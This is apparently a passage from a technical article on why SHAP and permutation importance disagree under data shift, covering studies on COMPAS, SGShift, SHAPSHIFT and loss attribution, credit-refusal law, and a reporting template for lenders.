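Zafar and colleagues altered the age and race features in the COMPAS data and measured the random forest's false positive rate, the share of defendants who didn't reoffend but were predicted to.

| Group | Original data | Weak shift | Strong shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected | 37.84% | 44.50% | 70.39% |
| Privileged | 10.17% | 13.23% | 36.17% |

Accuracy fell by only about four percentage points in each group under the strong shift. Age was not among the top five SHAP features before or after the shift, so an auditor who looked only at that list would have no reason to suspect a problem with age.

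The shift harmed both groups by raising their false positive rates, and which group it harmed more depends on whether one compares differences or ratios. Zafar and colleagues describe the increase as disproportionately harmful to the protected group, whose rate rose by 33 percentage points, compared with 26 for the privileged group, widening the gap between them. But the privileged group's rate more than tripled, while the protected group's rate less than doubled.

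At least some SHAP values must have changed for each person the model newly flagged, because with a fixed background the values add up to a higher total when the prediction rises. Comparing the signed average SHAP values for each group would probably have shown which features raised the predictions, information that the top-five list omitted.

### Problems with the design

Zafar and colleagues propose using a surrogate model alongside SHAP. The surrogate is a single decision tree trained to imitate the classifier's predictions. The tree's most important features changed much more than SHAP's did, which they interpret as greater sensitivity to data shift.

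However, they trained a new surrogate tree on the altered data, while the classifier behind the SHAP values stayed fixed. Small changes in the training rows can produce a very different tree, even when the rows come from the same population. On the spending data with Gaussian noise, the random forest's AUC was practically unchanged (0.870 before and after), yet the old and new surrogate trees shared only two of their top five features. To tell whether the shift caused this, they would have needed to train surrogates on several unaltered samples and measure how much those trees differed.

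Their full monitoring system has the same weakness. It raises an alert if the SHAP or surrogate features change too much, if a detector finds a shift in the raw data, or if performance estimated from the model's confidence has fallen. It raised an alert in all 22 combinations of data, noise and model, but they included no unshifted data as a control, so this result doesn't show whether the system also raises alerts when the data haven't shifted. They acknowledge the risk of false alarms and the need for negative tests.

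Their explanation for SHAP's stability is also mistaken. They describe TreeSHAP, the SHAP algorithm for tree models, as if it fitted local linear models like LIME, but it calculates its values from the trees themselves. A simpler explanation for the stable rankings is that SHAP doesn't measure performance and a ranking discards most of the information in the SHAP values.

Some of the reported scores can't be right. For the random forest on the crime data with uniform noise, the top-five Jaccard overlap is given as 55.56%, but two lists of five features can only have an overlap of 0%, 11%, 25%, 43%, 67% or 100%. Elsewhere, the share of the top five features that kept their positions is given as 33%, but it must be a multiple of 20%. These errors don't affect the synthetic or COMPAS results, but they are a reason to treat small differences in the scores with caution.

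### Why the two studies don't conflict

Mougan and colleagues compare whole distributions of SHAP values. Zafar and colleagues average the absolute values, rank the averages and compare the top of the lists. Averaging, ranking and comparing only the top features can each hide a change, as the table shows for three exact models with the old data as the background.

| Model and shift | Average SHAP values | SHAP importance | Importance shares |
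|---|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂, correlation rises from 0 to 0.2 | both rise from 0 to 0.10 | both rise from 0.318 to 0.325 | stay at 50 / 50 |
| x₁ + x₂, features swap ranges | change from 0 to +1 and −1 | both rise from 0.25 to 1.00 | stay at 50 / 50 |
| 3x₁ + x₂, noise added to both features | stay at 0 | rise from 2.39 and 0.80 to 3.39 and 1.13 | stay at 75 / 25 |

The distribution of SHAP values changes in all three cases, but the importance shares stay the same. In the first case, the change raises SHAP importance by only 2%, yet a test detects it with p-values below 10⁻¹⁴⁷.

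Mougan and colleagues found the same contrast. When they raised both features of a simulated dataset by 1, the distributions of SHAP values changed but the ranking of the features did not. On the income data, their ranking-based measure often stopped responding once the new group made up 20% to 40% of the rows, although the shift was still growing.

Comparing whole distributions also has limits. In the third case, a logistic regression detector would miss the change because the average SHAP values are still zero. A detector based on decision trees could find it from the wider spread. In the second case, either detector would find a large change, but if the label is still x₁ + x₂, the model is as accurate as before. Mougan and colleagues show that SHAP values can reveal a change in how the model responds to new data, and Zafar and colleagues show that a stable ranking doesn't mean the model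 still works. Neither result supports using SHAP alone to monitor performance.

### Attributing the change itself to features

An analyst can ask directly which features account for what changed in a shift, instead of comparing importance computed before and after it. The answer depends on whether the change is in the predictions, the model's performance or the relation between features and label.

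PRoFILE, an early method to address data shift, measured the importance of features but did not explain what had changed. In *Accurate and Robust Feature Importance Estimation under Distribution Shifts*, Thiagarajan, Narayanaswamy and colleagues (2020) trained a second network alongside the classifier to estimate the classifier's loss on each row. They then masked one feature at a time and recorded the rise in estimated loss. This perturbation-based method needs no labels for the new data.

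In tests on simulated data whose feature correlations or variances had changed, PRoFILE reportedly identified influential features better than existing methods such as LIME. The tests masked the highest-ranked features and measured how much the prediction changed, which is close to how PRoFILE produces its scores. Its loss estimator learns from old labels, so it cannot detect a later concept shift.

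SGShift looks for concept shift and requires labelled new data. Lyu, Turcan and Wilder (2025), in *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution*, keep the old model's output and add a correction:

new output = old output + δ₁x₁ + δ₂x₂ + … + δ_Mx_M

They choose the coefficients δ to reduce the loss on the new data, with a penalty that sets many of them to zero. The features with nonzero coefficients are those whose relation to the label appears to have changed. For example, if the old model is 3x₁ + x₂ and the label has become 3x₁ − x₂, the ideal correction is −2x₂. The method selects x₂, whereas the old model's SHAP values don't change.

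Lyu and colleagues took three medical datasets and changed the relation between the label and some randomly chosen features. They used AUC to measure how well each method separated the changed features from the rest. When only a few features had changed, a version of SGShift that uses knockoffs to limit false discoveries scored between 0.86 and 0.99, while a SHAP-based method scored between 0.76 and 0.82. The SHAP-based method trained separate models on the old and new data and compared their SHAP values, so it could respond to the new labels.

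The knockoff version also did best when most features had changed. The basic version of SGShift didn't always beat SHAP. On the COVID-19 data, it scored 0.80 and SHAP scored 0.86 when the simulated labels came from the same type of model as the one being tested. The knockoff version needed little new data. On one dataset, it found more than half of the changed features from 100 new rows while wrongly selecting 5% of the others.

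Lyu and colleagues also examined 87 cases in which an income model trained on one US state performed worse in another. In every case, a correction that used fewer than half of the features recovered 90% of the lost performance, and in many cases fewer than 5% were enough. Other features' relations to income may also have changed, because one feature can stand in for others that are correlated with it.

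A lender may instead want to know why its average predicted risk has changed. Explaining that change doesn't require labels. In *SHAPSHIFT*, Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues (2026) apply the Shapley formula to changes in the population. A decision tree's average prediction depends on the share of people who take each branch, so they replace the old shares with the new ones in every possible order and average each replacement's effect.

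In the 100-person loan example with a tree that splits on income first, 50% of applicants originally had low incomes, and 80% of those had high debt. If these shares change to 30% and 90%, the average predicted risk falls from 0.310 to 0.238.

| Change in the applicants | Effect if it comes first | Effect if it comes second | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer have low incomes | −0.084 | −0.092 | −0.088 |
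| More of the low earners have high debt | +0.020 | +0.012 | +0.016 |
| Total | | | −0.072 |

SHAP importance would not separate these two changes, because it scores features rather than groups of people. For models other than single trees, Bewley and colleagues use one tree to represent the changes in the population and report how much of the shift in predictions it leaves unexplained. Across 250 shifts between US states and years, the unexplained part averaged less than 6% for each type of model they tested. But the method explains only the predictions, so it cannot show whether a fall in predicted risk means that applicants have become safer or that the model now underestimates their risk.

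In *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance*, Decker, Thon and colleagues (2024) try to explain a fall in performance before labels for the new data arrive. They use optimal transport to pair new rows with similar old rows, keeping the total distance between pairs as small as possible, and give each new row the label of its match. They then restore the old values in different combinations of features and use the Shapley formula to divide the estimated change in loss among the features.

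Suppose a software fault records some applicants' incomes as zero. If the method matches them with similar old applicants, replacing the zeros with the old applicants' incomes should remove most of the estimated loss, so the method attributes most of that loss to income. The calculation resembles SHAP with a matched row as the background, except that it explains the loss instead of the prediction.

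The borrowed labels are the main weakness. Decker and colleagues prove that if the label probabilities of matched rows differ by at most ε, the estimated loss is within 2ε of the true loss, for losses between 0 and 1. The difference is likely to be small when a sensor or data feed is faulty, because the measurement changes but the outcome does not. In a recession, however, an applicant may be much more likely to default than a similar borrower was a year earlier, and the borrowed label would not reflect the change.

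They also compared their method with taking the difference between the Shapley values of matched examples. They simulated eight kinds of camera fault on images of handwritten digits and measured how well each method's scores correlated with the true change in loss when they restored parts of the image. The correlations were between 0.45 and 0.82 for their method, but only 0.01 to 0.32 for the differences in Shapley values. These figures are for pixels and may not carry over to tabular data, such as loan applications. But the results do show that the features whose Shapley values change most can differ from those responsible for the drop in performance.

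## Deciding what to trust and report when the measures disagree

Once an analyst has ruled out noise and found the cause of a disagreement, the next step depends on what the scores are for. People use importance scores to support three kinds of claim, and a score can be good evidence for one kind but no evidence for another.

| Kind of claim | Example | Suitable evidence |
|---|---|---|
| What the model computed | "Your debt raised your predicted risk" | SHAP values, or the change in output when the feature changes |
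| What the model's accuracy depends on | "Wrong debt figures would cause more errors" | permutation importance on labelled rows |
| What holds in the world | "People with more debt default more often" | a measure chosen for the exact relation in question |

The spurious feature in the small model moved every prediction without improving any, so the first claim can be true when the second is false. Ewald and colleagues use the model x₁ − x₂ to show that the second can be true when the third is false. The two features are identical, so the model always predicts zero. This is the best possible prediction, because the label is random noise unrelated to either feature. Shuffling x₁ raises the squared loss from 1 to 3, so the model's accuracy depends on having the correct x₁, even though x₁ contains no information about the label.

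An accurate model can have the same problem. In a simulation with 10,000 rows, Ewald and colleagues fitted a linear regression with interactions that explained 99.7% of the variance in the test data. The model included the term 0.36x₁ − 0.36x₂, where x₂ was a near-copy of x₁ and neither was related to the outcome. The two parts cancelled out until shuffling one feature broke its match with the other, so permutation importance marked both as relevant. Permutation importance also missed a feature that was related to the outcome, probably because the model relied on a near-copy of it.

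### Choosing a measure for claims about the world

"Related to the outcome" can mean several things. In an example from Ewald and colleagues, a doctor wants to know which biomarkers are associated with a disease, whether a given biomarker is worth measuring alongside all the others, and whether a smaller group of biomarkers could replace it. No single score can answer all three questions.

| Question | Measure | Main condition |
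|---|---|---|
| Is the feature informative on its own? | Train a model on that feature alone and compare it with a constant prediction | The model is close to the best possible one |
| Does it add to all the other features? | Conditional shuffling | The shuffle reproduces how the features relate |
| Does it add to all the other features? | Retrain without the feature | Both models are close to the best possible ones |
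| Does it add to a chosen group? | Train on the group with and without the feature | Both models are close to the best possible ones |

Ordinary permutation importance can be used to answer the question in the first row only if the features are independent of one another among examples with the same label, which is rarely realistic. SHAP importance is not in the table because its calculation doesn't use the labels.

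A score of zero is weaker evidence than a positive score, because the model may have failed to learn a real relation. A feature can also be uninformative alone but essential in combination with another. For example, two yes/no features may be independent and evenly split, with a label that is 1 when exactly one of them is "yes". Neither feature predicts the label by itself, but together they determine it.

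None of these measures shows that changing a feature would change the outcome. Symptoms help a doctor diagnose a disease, but treating the symptoms doesn't cure it. Causal claims need an experiment or knowledge of the causes.

### Reasons for a refused applicant

A refused applicant needs to know what the model computed from their application. Permutation importance can't show this because it gives one set of feature scores for the whole population. The lender should use the applicant's interventional SHAP values, computed with the model that made the decision and the data it received. The background data should match the comparison group used in the refusal letter, such as all recent applicants or only approved ones.

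If those SHAP values disagree with permutation importance, the lender has no reason to change the letter. Disagreement between repeated SHAP runs is more serious, because the reasons given to the applicant would depend on the random seed. The lender should add background rows until the leading reasons stop changing, and treat near-ties as ties.

When SHAP disagrees with the effect of changing one feature, the lender must keep the reasons for a refusal separate from advice on what to change. Under the rule that flags anyone with missed payments or high debt, an applicant with both problems has two true reasons for refusal, but fixing only one of them would not help. Before giving advice, the lender should therefore run the model on all the changes it plans to recommend together. It should not promise that the result will hold, because the model or the applicant's other features may change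 while the applicant acts on the explanation (Mishra et al., 2021).

United States law also concerns the actual reasons for a model's decision. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require lenders to give specific, principal reasons for a refusal. The law firm Goodwin (2022) explains that citing internal standards or a failing credit score is not enough. The official commentary, quoted by the trade association CDIA, requires lenders to disclose the actual reasons even if the applicant may not see how they relate to creditworthiness. According to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Circular 2023-03* (2023), lenders can't rely on a standard checklist unless the reasons on it are specific and include the principal ones.

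In May 2025 the CFPB withdrew its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), which applied these duties to complex algorithms, but the duties themselves come from the Act and the regulation. A revision of Regulation B took effect on 21 July 2026. The three changes listed in Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) concern discrimination, discouraging applicants and special credit programmes, not the reasons for a refusal.

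Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act gives people a right to a clear and meaningful explanation when a decision based on a high-risk system significantly harms them. The explanation must cover the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. Secure Privacy, a compliance company, lists credit scoring as a high-risk use.

Most of the Act has applied since 2 August 2026, but Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) explains that amendments postponed the rules for classifying such systems to 2 December 2027. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, gives the same dates. Article 86 is outside the postponed sections, so it appears to apply as of late 2026, but it is uncertain how far a refused borrower can rely on it before the classification rules apply.

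### Auditing a model

An auditor may want to know whether the model uses a characteristic or whether the model works equally well for different groups. To check whether the model uses the characteristic, the auditor should compute signed SHAP values and the change in output after shuffling, separately for each group. If the characteristic is not an input, the auditor should look for features that stand in for it and shuffle them together.

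To check performance, the auditor should start with each group's error rates on recent labelled rows. A list of top features can't replace these rates. In the COMPAS forest, for example, false positive rates rose while age stayed outside the top five features. The auditor can then compute permutation importance separately for each group to see which features the model's accuracy depends on in that group.

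If a feature has high SHAP importance but almost no permutation importance, the auditor should keep both scores. A feature that changes predictions about people without improving those predictions may be what the auditor is looking for. The auditor can test the feature by fixing it at its average, as in the small model.

### Monitoring after deployment

Until labels arrive, an analyst can monitor only the inputs, the predictions and the SHAP values. The training rows should remain the SHAP background, so that a change in the applicants shows up in the average signed SHAP values. Once the labels arrive, the analyst should measure loss and accuracy first, then compare raw permutation scores on old and new rows.

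If the SHAP shares have changed but the permutation scores haven't, the analyst should look for a shift in the applicants or a fault in the data feed. If the permutation scores have changed but the SHAP shares haven't, the relation between the features and the outcome may have changed, and the analyst should consider retraining. If neither has changed, the model may still be failing, as the small model did when noise was added to both features.

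### Dropping features

A developer who wants a model with fewer features needs to know how well a new model would do without a given feature. Neither SHAP nor permutation importance measures this, because both describe the existing model. The developer can test it directly by retraining without the feature and comparing the loss on held-out rows with the full model's, using several splits of the data. Testing 50 features on ten splits requires training 500 reduced models as well as the ten full ones. SHAP and permutation importance can help the developer choose which features to test first. If a feature scores low on one and high on the other, the developer should test it before dropping it.

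When retraining, the developer should also remove features one at a time and test the remaining ones again after each removal. If two features are copies, removing either one won't reduce the model's performance, but removing both may reduce it a lot. A redundant feature may also be worth keeping as a backup if the two could stop matching after a data shift.

Ewald and colleagues describe a check for features that look useful by chance. The analyst shuffles the labels, retrains the model, recomputes permutation importance, and repeats this many times. The results show what scores to expect when no feature is related to the label. With many features, the analyst needs a correction for multiple tests, because at the 5% level about two or three of 50 useless features would look important by chance.

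### How practitioners settle disagreements

In practice, people often choose between explanations less systematically. In 2022, Krishna and colleagues reported interviews with 25 data scientists at three US technology and financial companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods to explain the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. All but one thought that scores from different methods were not directly comparable, so they compared the top features, their order and their signs instead. The researchers recruited through groups interested in explainable machine learning, so the figures may be too high for data scientists in general.

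They also surveyed 25 people, 13 from universities and 12 from industry. Each person saw five pairs of explanations for a neural network trained on COMPAS, chosen because they conflicted. When people saw a disagreement, they picked Kernel SHAP 67% of the time it was on offer, and a method based on the model's gradients only 7% of the time. Their reasons fell into three main groups:

| Reason for preferring one explanation | Share |
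|---|---|
| The method has better theory or is more recent | 33% |
| The explanation matches intuition | 32% |
| LIME and SHAP suit tabular data | 23% |

Fourteen people said they had encountered such disagreements at work. Seven resolved them with personal rules of thumb, five had no clear method, and two used another metric, such as fidelity to the model. The paper's headline figure, that 86% relied on ad hoc rules or were unsure, therefore refers to 12 of these 14 people. Nearly half of those surveyed had also been interviewed, so the survey and interview samples are not independent.

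This is weak evidence of how common each habit is, but preferring the explanation that matches your intuition is a bad one, because it makes you less likely to discover that the model is doing something unexpected. Picking the explanation with the best fidelity score may not resolve the disagreement either, because *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* found that such metrics also conflict on tabular classifiers. The newer fraud-review study by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues showed that confidence isn't a good guide either.

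### Do SHAP rankings predict what a model will do?

Two tests from 2026 compare SHAP values with a model's behaviour without a correct explanation as a reference. Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, use metamorphic testing, which checks whether software's results change as expected when its inputs change. They trained 85 models on Californian house prices and 85 on wine quality scores, and kept the 16 housing models and 27 wine models with a squared error within 15% of the best. They then shifted features by a fixed amount in 50 test rows. The table shows how often SHAP failed four of their checks.

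| Expected result | Housing failures | Wine failures |
|---|---|---|
| Shifting the top feature moves the prediction more than shifting the bottom one | 6% | 26% |
| If two models share a top feature, shifting it moves both predictions the same way | 1% | 14% |
| If two models have different top features, each responds more to its own | 76% | 66% |
| The top two features' effects are in the same ratio as their SHAP values | 51% | 70% |

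The 14% figure is a reason for caution about models more than about SHAP. Two equally accurate models can have the same feature as the main reason for a prediction and still respond in opposite directions when that feature changes. The third check applied to only 10% to 12% of comparisons, but the results were poor. It requires two conditions to hold, and if each held by chance half the time, independently, the check would fail 75% of the time. Spieker and colleagues conclude that differences between the explanations of similar models often come from the explainer rather than the models.

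However, a failed check doesn't always mean that the SHAP values are wrong, as Spieker and colleagues acknowledge. In the small model 3x₁ + x₂, an applicant with x₁ = 0.1 and x₂ = 1 has SHAP values of 0.3 and 1, so x₂ ranks first. But increasing x₁ by 1 raises the score by 3, while increasing x₂ by 1 raises it by only 1. The SHAP values are exact, but they depend on how far each feature is from its average, while the shift measures how sensitive the score is to each feature. This model would fail the first check for 20% of applicants, not far below the 26% for wine. Both datasets are also for predicting a number, so the rates may differ for classifiers.

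In *Assessing Explanation Fragility of SHAP using Counterfactuals*, Käsbohrer, Mair and Jiang (2026) use the tool DiCE to generate counterfactuals for each row, which are plausible altered rows that would get a different decision from the classifier. They combine counterfactuals from several random seeds, remove duplicates and keep the nearest ones. They then compute SHAP values in log-odds for the original and altered rows, using the same background data, and record how much each feature's SHAP value changes. They apply this method to four datasets used in fairness research, with logistic regression, a neural network and several kinds of tree model, and compare the stability of the SHAP values between groups of people.

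They warn that small, realistic changes can shift SHAP values a lot. But some movement is correct, because the prediction has changed and the SHAP values must add up to the new total. Suppose the log-odds rise by 0.4. If two SHAP values change by +0.5 and −0.1, most of their movement reflects the change in the prediction. If they change by +3.0 and −2.6, most of the movement cancels out, and the applicant's reasons depend heavily on a small difference in the data. An analyst should compare the movement in the SHAP values with the change in the output.

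### What disagreement says about explanations

Two correct measures of different quantities can rank features differently, so the frequent disagreements that Krishna and colleagues take as a sign that practitioners may be relying on misleading explanations can have another cause. When x₂ rose by 3 for everyone in the small model, SHAP with the old background ranked x₂ first, while permutation importance still ranked x₁ first. A difference in what is measured cannot explain disagreement between repeated runs of one method on one model. If the main reason given for a refusal changes with the random seed, the explanation is unreliable for that applicant.

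Others, including Sarpong and Commey, consider disagreement normal because the methods define importance differently. But this view could be used to excuse any result, and a lender could pick whichever measure hides a problem. Analysts can guard against this by choosing the measure in advance and testing the proposed cause of a disagreement. For example, if they think the gap comes from squared loss, they can average the squared SHAP values and see whether the gap closes. If a gap larger than the noise remains, something else, such as extrapolation, is responsible.

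Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that high-stakes decisions call for interpretable models instead of explanations of black boxes. Anyone can read a short scoring formula, so there is no need to estimate what the model computed. The usual objection is that simpler models are less accurate. In tests by Spieker and colleagues, every linear and polynomial model had an error more than 15% above the lowest on both datasets. But in tests by Krishna and colleagues, logistic regression matched the best model's 84% accuracy on COMPAS and was one percentage point behind the best on German credit data.

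A lender should therefore try an interpretable model first and find out how much accuracy it would lose. Even a readable formula shows only how the model computes its predictions. If two features carry the same information, the coefficients may split the weight between them arbitrarily. The coefficients also don't show whether the relationships will still hold after a recession.

### A reporting template

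A report on feature importance should begin with the claim the scores are meant to support and the model's accuracy on the rows used. It should also say how the features were encoded, which *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) identifies as another choice that affects the results. Every report should include the spread between repeated runs, because Hwang and colleagues found that SHAP explanations can vary even when the model is confident. The entries below are for the invented lender with eight features.

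| Item | SHAP importance | Permutation importance |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Interventional SHAP, in probabilities | Ordinary shuffling, model not retrained |
| Background data | 1,000 random training rows, redrawn for each run | None; new values come from the evaluated rows |
| Evaluated data | 5,000 recent applications with known outcomes, resampled for each run | The same applications, resampled for each run |
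| Perturbation | Combinations of features replaced with background values | One feature shuffled at a time |
| Metric | Average absolute SHAP value | Rise in squared loss |
| Repeat-run spread | 95% of distances between ten runs below 0.10 | 95% of distances between ten runs below 0.20 |

The typical distance between the two methods' rankings, measured as one minus Spearman's correlation, was 0.43. The lender can therefore report that both methods rank income first but that their rankings differ by more than the noise. The lender should next check whether missed payments, which rank much higher under SHAP, make the predictions more accurate or only change them.
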